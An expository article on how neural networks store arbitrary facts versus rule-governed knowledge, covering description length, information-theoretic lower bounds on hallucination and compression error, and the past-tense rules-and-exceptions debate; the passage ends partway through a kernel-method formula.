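# Arbitrary Facts and Rule-Governed Knowledge in Neural Networks: How Each Is Stored and Which Errors Scale Removes

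## Facts without a pattern and knowledge that follows rules

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using examples, and a network trained on enough text can translate, write code and answer questions about history. Some of what it learns follows a rule, as addition does, so a person who can add doesn't need a list of sums. Other facts follow no rule. A person can't work out a stranger's birthday from the stranger's name or job, and has to look it up or remember it.

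Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish "arbitrary" facts from "systematic" ones. Arbitrary facts include what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Their example of a systematic fact is 572 < 120523, which a language model can get right by applying a rule, even if it has never seen that comparison. They saw no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, but language models make errors on both kinds. How far a bigger model or longer training removes these errors may depend on the kind of fact.

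### Parameters, training and error

A neural network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the network as a function from inputs to outputs, which changes whenever the parameters change. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some parameters, adds others, and puts the result through a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In a language model, the input is text cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer.

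Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program gives the network an example, computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the output was from the correct one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next, averaged over the training data. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a single prediction is 0 when the probability is 1 and rises by one unit each time the probability halves.

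Training error is the share of wrong answers on the examples a network trained on, and test error is the share on examples that researchers held back as test data. Generalization means answering correctly on cases that were not in the training data. Memorization means storing information about particular training examples that the general pattern of the data does not supply. Test error is a good measure of whether a network can add but a poor measure of whether it has learned birthdays, because the best possible guess about an unfamiliar person is right only about once in 365 tries. The sensible test for birthdays is whether the network can reproduce the dates it trained on.

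People who expect "scale" to remove an error may mean more parameters, more training data, more training computation, or more computation at answer time. Training computation grows with the size of the network and the amount of text it processes, so training on the same text ten times raises computation without adding data. Computation at answer time grows when a model writes intermediate text, often called thinking, before it answers, because every extra token requires computation. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this "inference-time scaling" with improving models' capabilities over the previous year.

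Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The parameters take up about 32 gigabytes on disk and the text about 7 terabytes, more than two hundred times as much, so the model cannot store a copy of all its training text.

### Sums, birthdays and the length of a description

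What a model must store and what it has room for can both be measured in bits, the unit Shannon (1948) supplied in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A message chosen from M equally likely possibilities carries log₂ M bits, so a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols sends five bits per symbol. Shannon preferred a logarithmic measure partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one.

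When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is the entropy, H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because a good code can use very few bits for the frequent heads. No code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy.

If 10,000 people have birthdays that fall independently and evenly over the year, each date carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and the whole table carries about 85,000 bits. Real births cluster a little by season, which lowers both figures slightly. These figures count only the dates. The question supplies the names, but a network must also tell them apart.

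An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 contains 10,000 sums. The answers run from 0 to 198, so a plain list needs about 7.6 bits for each, or 76,000 bits in all. As lists, the two tables are about the same size. But a line of code about fifty characters long, or roughly 400 bits, can print all the sums. A few more characters extend it to all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers.

Description length captures this difference because it measures a particular table, whereas entropy alone describes only a source of messages. Its strictest form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the table and stops. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the counting argument for why random birthdays are unlikely to compress much. There are 2ⁿ strings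 of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs that are c bits shorter, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings can have such a program. The chance of saving even 20 bits on a random table of birthdays is therefore below one in a million.

A network enters this accounting in two places, which Freeborn sets out with a formula from statistics known as minimum description length:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, which is whatever the learner has stored, and L(D | H) is the length of what must still be specified about the data given that hypothesis. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if the total is shorter than a plain list of the data. For the sums, L(H) is about 400 bits and L(D | H) is zero. For the birthdays, a learner that has stored only the fact that people have birthdays has a tiny L(H) and an L(D | H) of 85,000 bits. If it has stored the whole table, L(H)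 is 85,000 bits and L(D | H) is zero. Learning the birthdays therefore moves bits from L(D | H) to L(H) without reducing the total.

The loss measures the remaining term directly. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses a model's probabilities to encode a text, and the length of the code is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Morris and colleagues use this fact to measure what a model has stored. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has a loss of 8.5 bits on each birthday. To bring the loss to zero on all 10,000 birthdays, training has to store 85,000 bits in the parameters. A model's capacity is the most information it can store about its training data.

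Knowledge is rule-governed if a description much shorter than the list of its cases can reproduce it. An arbitrary fact is an association that the model must store because the answer cannot be derived from anything else it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) model arbitrary facts mathematically by choosing one right answer to each question at random, independently of all the others. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones.

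A short program that reproduces a table proves that the table has a pattern, but no general procedure can prove that a given table has none, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Experimenters therefore generate facts at random when they want to be as sure as the counting argument allows that the facts are arbitrary.

### Most knowledge is mixed

The English past tense has a rule and exceptions to it. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) use the examples "jump" and "jumped", and "go" and "went". Linguists have long argued over whether one mechanism or two produce these regular and irregular forms. The shortest description of the past tense is the rule plus a list of the verbs that break it.

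Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, shows how a case like this can gradually become disordered. He prints rectangles of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, then adds random noise that changes some of the dots. Naming one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a few exceptions are easy to list, but the description grows as they become more common. If chance has flipped a quarter of the dots, even the best code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, compared with 900 for a dot-by-dot copy, and if it has flipped half, the code saves nothing. Data can therefore be more or less patterned. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that storing an exception separately can protect the rule, because a learner that tried to fit penguins into its general account of birds might describe other birds less well.

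A founding year is mixed in another way. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test of obscure factual knowledge, that the year doesn't have to be treated as an arbitrary 32-bit number. An institution probably dates from between 1500 and 2025, which leaves some 500 possibilities, or 9 bits. Knowing which 40 years the founder worked reduces this to about 5.3 bits. A model has to store those bits, because nothing in the founder's life determines which of the 40 years it was.

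A model can also apply rules to the facts it has stored. With 10,000 birthdays and a rule for comparing dates, a model can determine which of any two people has the earlier birthday in the year. This lets it answer nearly 50 million questions with no storage beyond the table of birthdays and the rule, but one wrong date in the table can spoil thousands of comparisons. Li excludes questions that a rule can answer, including those that need arithmetic on years, so that the test measures storage rather than reasoning.

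### A pattern in the data, a pattern found, a right answer

It is easy to slide from "addition has a rule" to "the network adds correctly", but two further questions lie in between.

Whether data have a pattern depends only on the data. Dennett says a pattern exists if some description of the data is more efficient than a word-for-word copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Whether training finds the pattern depends on the network and how it is trained. An extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret key into a long string of digits. Finzi and colleagues explain that if such generators are as secure as cryptographers conjecture, no feasible computation can distinguish the string from random digits without the key. Although the program and key describe the string very briefly, a network would have to store it piece by piece.

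Addition is a milder case. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. On one version of the leaderboard, the smallest entry with parameters set by design, whether by a person or a program, had 10 parameters. The smallest entry trained on examples had 62, and both scored 100%. The agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI system for research, has since designed an entry with 5 parameters that passes all 10,010 of the contest's checks. The first two trained entries, by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, had 1,644 and 6,080 parameters. Much of the progress since those first entries came from better designs and training recipes, so a small network's failure to learn a rule does not show that the network is too small to hold it.

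The third question is whether the network answers new cases correctly, which it may not do even if it has found a pattern. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on the function f(x) = x using only even numbers. The network gave correct answers for other even numbers nearby but nonsense for odd ones. Any pattern it had learned fit the training examples but was not the intended rule. An image classifier can fail in the same way if it relies on backgrounds that happen to accompany certain objects in its training pictures.

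A correct answer to a question from the training data is even harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. The model may have stored the digits, which takes about 100 bits, or it may calculate them, and the answer looks the same either way. Farné and colleagues therefore measure two error rates in the same network, one for recalling randomly assigned answers and one for applying the rule to unseen inputs.

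### The simple prediction

Counting bits suggests that scale should matter more for storing arbitrary facts than for applying a rule. At the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in much larger transformers, 62 parameters would hold about 26 birthdays. The same number can add any two ten-digit numbers in the contest's test. This comparison somewhat understates the parameters addition needs, because the contest lets entrants tailor the network's design to the task and does not count fixed codes for digit positions, so part of the rule sits outside the 62 parameters. Even so, 10,000 birthdays would need about 24,000 parameters, and twice as many birthdays would need twice as many parameters, while a longer list of sums would need no more.

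Li likewise expects that better designs and training methods will fit skills such as reasoning and parsing into ever fewer parameters, but that they cannot reduce the number of bits in a fact that cannot be inferred from anything else.

Errors on arbitrary facts should fall only as storage and exposure grow. More parameters make room for more facts, more training data add missing facts, and repeated passes over the data give the model more chances to store each one. More computation at answer time should not help, because a date cannot be deduced from a name. But errors on a rule can disappear even in a small model once it learns the rule, and more computation at answer time may also help, since some rules take many steps to apply.

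Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, one question that a rule can answer and one that requires an arbitrary fact. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its thinking, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. R1 was also trained differently, so the thinking may not fully explain the improvement. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to reply only if it knew, V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. Spelling out the name would not have helped. The prediction would be weakened if thinking helped a model recall arbitrary facts that it otherwise failed to give, or if a model kept making mistakes with a rule that its parameters demonstrably contained.

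## Theory: the least error possible on facts without a pattern

Counting bits shows only how much a learner must store. Two groups of mathematical results put lower limits on how often it must err when it has missed a fact or lacks room for it. These limits hold for any learner that meets the results' conditions, whatever its design. The first group limits coverage errors, which occur on facts that never appeared in the training data. The second limits compression errors, which occur on facts that the learner saw but stored too imprecisely.

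### Estimating what the training data leave out

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything people write on the subject. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement drawn this way gives a birthday that is not in the set. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, even though it depends on facts that nobody has collected. The estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample that consists of singletons, or facts that appear exactly once.

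This works because a new statement is much like one removed from the set at random. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements, its birthday is missing from the other 999 only if it was a singleton. When 200 of the statements are singletons, that happens 20% of the time, so the birthday in a new statement will be missing from the set about 20% of the time too.

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to bound how often a language model hallucinates, or generates plausible falsehoods. They assume that the model is trained on text without errors, writes statements without a prompt, and is calibrated. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text, just as it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

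A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly the total probability that they have in real text. But if the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true. For any one lunch there are a great many combinations of food and restaurant that would make the statement false, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

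hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. No much stronger bound is possible in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It repeats facts from its training data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

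The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same data faces the same limit. More data help only if they lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in the lopsided distributions common in language, the share of items that appear just once often stays constant as the dataset grows. But most published articles are mentioned repeatedly in other articles, indexes and CVs, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

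### Generating an answer and judging one

The 2023 bound is uninformative for many birthday questions. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, its third term is 0.82, larger than most singleton rates. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a tighter version that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They derived it by comparing generation with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a learner only judges whether a given response is valid.

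Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Real text follows a distribution p that contains only valid responses. A base model, which has had only its initial training on text, has learned a distribution p̂, and its error rate err is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. The judging test takes half its examples from p and half at random from E. Any language model can take the test if the tester counts a response as "valid" whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of examples the model then misjudges is err_iiv, and

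err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the responses above the threshold.

The proof relates each kind of misjudgment to how often the model generates errors. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The other misjudgments are valid responses below the threshold. These have some total probability in real text, and a calibrated model must give the same total to everything below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that total can go to valid responses, because there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

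Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If a model gave the responses above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a single factor would lower its loss, and training usually makes such easy improvements. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The bound therefore applies mainly to base models. A system that isn't calibrated can avoid errors entirely, for example by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database and replying "I don't know" to all others.

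For arbitrary facts, the proof needs one more step. If the training data never answer a question, the learner's behaviour would be the same if chance picked the right answer only after training had ended. No judge can then do better than a coin toss on that question, so 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate sr estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

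err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this minimum, especially for smaller datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples, the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

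The 20% singleton rate is a share of all mentions, not of all people. If the data mention 200 people once and 80 people ten times each, singletons are 20% of the mentions but 71% of the people. A model with enough memory could store all 280 birthdays, including those of the singletons, so its errors would fall on people the data never mention.

The same reduction covers rules that a model cannot represent. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so across the two sentences it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error without learning any new facts.

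### How well singletons predict errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound on models whose training data they controlled. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could be this far below the singleton rate without violating the bound because miscalibration rose too. The strength of the relation varied with the type of model and the data, so a singleton count alone does not predict a particular model's error rate.

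They also tested the role of calibration by deliberately making models less calibrated. Near the end of training T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination in freely written biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition made hallucination worse, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Giving up calibration can therefore lower the error, as the formula permits, but not reliably.

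Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what makes hallucination unavoidable in this framework. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates never hallucinates. If a model does innovate, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then very likely almost all the probability it gives to new statements falls on falsehoods.

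This settles a doubt about whether enough training data would end hallucination. The doubt arises because one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which needs fewer assumptions than the formula above, contains an error term that grows with the number of training documents. With enough documents, the bound no longer guarantees any minimum error rate. Das and Srivastava removed this dependence without adding an assumption, but their bound is very weak. It divides the missing mass by one more than the number of facts. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the minimum error rate it guarantees is only 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

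The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true holds for arbitrary facts but not for rule-governed ones. A network can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, producing a new statement that is true. Many real facts lie in between. Kalai and Vempala mention people with predictable eating habits. A model can guess what these people had for lunch, which weakens the bound.

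Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues studied this middle ground in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). They assume a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should produce equal numbers of discoveries and falsehoods from the frontier. They trained language models to propose materials with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. A high singleton rate therefore indicates that a calibrated model will generate many new statements, but the structure of the subject determines how many are false.

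### Facts seen but stored imprecisely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, drop the assumption of calibration and limit the learner's memory instead. Each of N questions has an answer drawn at random from K equally likely options. The learner sees the answers to M questions, stores at most B bits, and must then answer all N questions without looking anything up. It can only guess on an unseen question, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

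The learner has B/M bits for each answer it has seen, and storing an answer perfectly takes log₂ K bits. If it has fewer, it must get some of these answers wrong, and rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest possible share of wrong answers. For example, with N = 1,000 questions, M = 800 of them seen, K = 10 possible answers to each and B = 1,600 bits, the learner has 2 bits per answer but needs about 3.32.

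The share follows from a count of possible answer sheets. There are 10⁸⁰⁰, or about 2²⁶⁵⁸, ways to fill in the 800 answers, but the memory has only 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. If each state produces one sheet, that sheet must stand in for about 2¹⁰⁵⁸ possible true ones. The sheets that differ from it in a share D of their answers number about

2^(M × [h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)])

where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The h(D) term counts the ways to place the errors, and the other term counts the wrong answers that could fill those places. This number reaches 2¹⁰⁵⁸ when D is about 0.193, so at least 19% of the answers to seen questions must be wrong.

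In general, keeping the share of errors down to D takes

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

bits per answer. Let D*(r) be the same relation read in reverse, giving the lowest error possible with r bits per answer. A memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the answers the learner saw, and the learner's replies cannot carry more than the memory from which it computes them. Its error on seen questions is therefore at least D*(B/M). Weighting seen and unseen questions by how common they are gives the full bound:

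error ≥ (M/N) × D*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

In the example, compression adds 15.5 percentage points of error and missing coverage adds 18, for a total of just over 33%. The table shows how the error changes with more memory, more data or both.

| Questions seen, out of 1,000 | Memory in bits | Least error on seen questions | Least error on unseen questions | Least error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
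| 800 | 1,600 | 19% | 90% | 33% |
| 800 | 3,200 | 0% | 90% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 28% | none unseen | 28% |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 1% | none unseen | 1% |

Doubling the memory removes the compression error but not the coverage error. Showing the learner every answer without adding memory lowers the overall error but makes the learner less reliable on the facts it had already seen. Wang and colleagues point out that more data need not hurt a learner that can ignore some of the facts. The formula does not include computation at answer time because it cannot add to what the memory holds.

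Wang and colleagues show that, for large numbers of facts, suitable codes come very close to the bound, but these codes have to encode all the answers together. A simpler learner that stored 481 answers perfectly and guessed the other 319 would be wrong on 36% of the seen questions instead of 19%. There is no evidence that neural networks use such efficient codes, so their errors may be well above the bound.

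The formula changes if one stored fact answers several questions. Suppose each base fact determines the answers to c questions through rules that the learner already knows:

error ≥ (cM/N) × D*(B/M) + (1 − cM/N) × (1 − 1/K)

M is now the number of base facts. With c = 10, only 80 base facts cover the same 800 questions, and storing them perfectly takes 266 bits instead of 2,658. The original 1,600 bits are more than enough, and the error falls to 18%. Another 20 base facts would cover the remaining questions.

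### Tests with invented facts

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They taught it invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The table gives the model's error on direct questions about these facts, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

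| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts and fell with the rank, as the theory predicts. In a related 32-billion-parameter model, the error on names outside the training set stayed close to 90%. That model also did worse when the questions were reworded, a recall failure that the bound does not cover.

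The results do not show that the adapters were full. The 28,672 digits carry only about 95,000 bits. A rank-4 adapter has roughly 3 million parameters, which could hold over 10 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Ten passes over the data may have been too little training to store the facts. Wang and colleagues therefore use rank only as a stand-in for memory and do not convert it into a value of B.

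Structure reduced the error, but by less than the formula would suggest. With 8,192 questions, the error was 45% when all answers were independent and 9% when each base fact determined ten answers. With 28,672 questions, the errors were 87% and 56%. The larger structured set had a higher error than the 8,192 independent questions, even though it contained only 2,868 base facts. The theory assumes the rules linking the questions are given, but a real model has to learn and apply them.

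### Uneven answers and the option not to answer

Real answers are rarely uniformly distributed. If half of all the questions had the same answer, a learner could get half of the unseen questions right by always giving that answer, and the stored answers would take fewer bits. Both parts of the bound would shrink, but neither would disappear as long as some uncertainty remained.

The bound also assumes that the learner must always answer and that it knows, without using memory, which questions it has seen. A learner that may say "I don't know" needs that information and must use memory to store it. By Wang and colleagues' formula, recording which 800 of the 1,000 questions were seen would take about 717 bits.

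Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse this task of telling known facts from everything else. They assume the learner has seen every fact, that it may reject any statement, and that facts are very rare among plausible statements. A learner that accepts all the facts and a share ε of the non-facts needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With ten bits per fact, for example, it would accept about one non-fact in a thousand. If a user tried all 365 dates for a stranger, and the mistakes were independent, such a learner would accept at least one date for about 30% of strangers. With 20 bits per fact, the share of strangers would fall to about 0.03%.

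Guo and Li also show which errors are best when memory is limited and the learner uses the usual logarithmic loss. The optimal learner is highly confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods, rather than forgetting some facts or spreading its doubt evenly. They saw the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models trained further on invented identifiers and real book numbers (ISBNs). Requiring more confidence before the model answers reduces these false acceptances but also makes it reject some facts it has stored.

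## Theory: learning a rule and its exceptions in one network

The limits on coverage and compression errors concern facts without a pattern, but a network must store these facts in the same parameters it uses for rules. The long debate over the English past tense was largely about how well one network can do both.

### The past-tense debate

Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". At the "goed" stage they can also form the past tense of made-up verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked". Adults don't say "goed" or "ricked", so many researchers concluded that the children had learned a rule.

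*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) reproduced these stages in a network that contained no explicit rule. The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and an adjustable weight between every input and every output. When an output unit was off but should have been on, training raised its weights from the active inputs, and in the opposite case it lowered them. Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network did well on the first ten, favoured forms like "comed" for about 20 passes after the new verbs were added, and ended with almost no errors on all 420. Adding so many regular verbs at once helped cause the errors like "comed", and Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that this sudden change exaggerated what a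 child experiences.

They explained the mechanism with a smaller network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern switched on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either unit 7 or unit 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8. They estimated that the network could reliably store at most eight unrelated associations, yet it learned all 18 patterns that followed the rule. It also learned a version in which one of the 18 broke the rule. After ten passes it still applied the rule to the exception, because training on the other 17 patterns kept adjusting the weights toward the rule. Once those 17 produced few errors, the exception had more influence on the weights. After 500 passes, with no new data or parameters, the network nearly always got the exception right.

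Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), argued for two mechanisms instead: people memorize irregular forms and use a rule to produce regular ones. The rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like, whereas the network could only associate particular sounds with other sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland had reported that the network got over 90% of sound features right on 86 verbs it had not trained on. Pinker and Prince scored whole words in the same test and found that the network failed on 24 of the 72 regular verbs. It turned "mail" into "membled" and "squat" into "squakt", and gave no clear output for "jump". In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)* (1988), however, they wrote that they had never claimed that networks of this type cannot learn the past-tense rule in principle.

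The two accounts also led to different predictions about people. If people use a rule and a separate list, children should acquire the rule suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage or a faulty gene could impair regular forms while sparing irregular ones. If a single network produces both, children should learn gradually, a verb's sound and meaning should affect whether they give it a regular form, and neither brain damage nor a faulty gene should impair regular forms alone.

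McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), concluded that the evidence favoured a single network on every point. In recordings of three children, the use of regular endings rose over about a year. Adults were more likely to use "frinked" as the past tense of the made-up verb "frink" when the context suggested a meaning like "blink" than when it suggested one like "drink". The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. One patient produced 69% of irregular forms correctly but only 20% of regular ones, as the two-mechanism account predicts. McClelland and Patterson suggested that the regular forms in that test were harder to pronounce because they ended in longer consonant clusters. McClelland had a side in the dispute, and Pinker thought the existing evidence supported his own theory.

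Later networks overcame many of the first one's failures. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Kirov and Cotterell used a network that reads and writes sounds in sequence. According to *Are we there yet?* (2019), such networks can reach near-perfect accuracy on both regular and irregular verbs from their training data. *How do we get there?* (2022) reports that Kirov and Cotterell's network was also nearly perfect on unseen regular verbs but got only 28.6% of unseen irregular ones right. These mistakes are mostly coverage errors, since little in the sound of an unfamiliar verb shows that it is irregular.

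High accuracy on regular verbs does not prove that a network applies a rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a learner that imitates similar known words gives the same answers on regular cases. The study therefore used less regular word formation to compare the language model GPT-J with a rule-based learner and an analogical one, and concluded that GPT-J generalized by analogy. Boleda, in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), argues that language models combine features of the symbolic and distributed approaches. The most important question for errors is whether learning the exceptions makes a network worse at the rule.

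### One learner, two tests

Farné and colleagues put this question in a form that mathematics can answer. Each input x in their Rules-and-Facts model is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve. A hidden "teacher" has a weight for each position in the list, written together as w⋆. Each training example gets its label y in one of two ways:

- with probability 1 − ε, from the rule y = sign(w⋆ · x), which is +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative
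- with probability ε, from a coin toss between +1 and −1

The learner trains on n examples, with nothing to mark which labels came from the coin. Its rule error, E_gen, is the share of new inputs on which its output differs from the teacher's. E_mem is the share of coin-toss labels it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 50% on both.

During training, the coin-toss labels are indistinguishable from noise. Half of them agree with the rule by chance, so the training data look like a rule with a fraction ε/2 of its labels flipped. Statisticians usually want a learner to ignore such flips. Work on "benign overfitting" has shown that a learner can sometimes fit every training label, even the wrong ones, and still do well on new cases, although ignoring some of the labels may let it do better still. Fitting the noise is at best harmless in that work, but here it is half of the task, because a learner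 that recovered the rule exactly and stored nothing else would get half of the facts wrong, like a speaker who always says "goed". Researchers had already shown that real networks can fit random labels, and Vitaly Feldman had argued that memorizing rare examples can help with new ones, but neither result measures recall and rule learning together.

The simplest learner is linear, with one weight per input number, like the teacher. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner's work on storage capacity shows how many labels it can fit when all of them are random. For large d, the limit is two labels per weight, or two bits per parameter. Farné and colleagues extend this to a mixture. If α = n/d is the number of examples per weight, the largest α at which the linear learner can fit everything satisfies

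1 = α × [1/2 − ((1 − ε)/π) × arctan(α(1 − ε)/π)]

With ε = 1 this gives Gardner's value of 2. With ε = 0.1 it gives about 3.8, so the learner can fit nearly twice as many examples when 90% of them follow a rule. But only about 0.38 of those 3.8 are arbitrary facts. The linear learner also has to turn its weights away from the teacher's to fit them, which makes it less accurate on the rule.

### How regularization trades one error for the other

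Training minimizes the total loss on the examples plus a penalty, λ/2 times the squared size of the weights. This penalty is a form of regularization. A small λ lets the learner adjust to individual examples, and a large λ holds it back. For large d, the two errors are

E_gen = (1/π) × arccos(m/√q)

E_mem = ½ × erfc(V/√(2q))

Here m measures how well the learner's outputs line up with the teacher's, and √q is the typical size of the learner's outputs. The learner has learned the rule exactly if m/√q is 1, and does no better than chance at the rule if m/√q is 0. V measures how strongly training on an example pulls the learner's output towards that example's label. The function erfc, which gives the area in the tails of a bell curve, falls towards zero as V grows. The learner gets a fact wrong when the other examples push its output the wrong way by more than V.

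Farné and colleagues compare the linear learner with kernel methods, which answer a new question by adding up the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. The kernel K(ρ) gives this similarity for two inputs with overlap ρ, which is 1 for an input and itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. The kernels they study are equivalent to infinitely wide two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer learns. In this model, only two properties of the kernel affect the errors:

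μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, μ₁, depends on the slope of the kernel near zero. It determines how much the faint resemblances among thousands of examples influence an answer, and a linear rule shows up in those resemblances. The second, μ⋆, is the extra similarity that an input has only to itself, which works like a separate memory slot for each example. Both appear in the formula for V:

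V = μ₁²/(λ + V̂) + μ⋆²/λ

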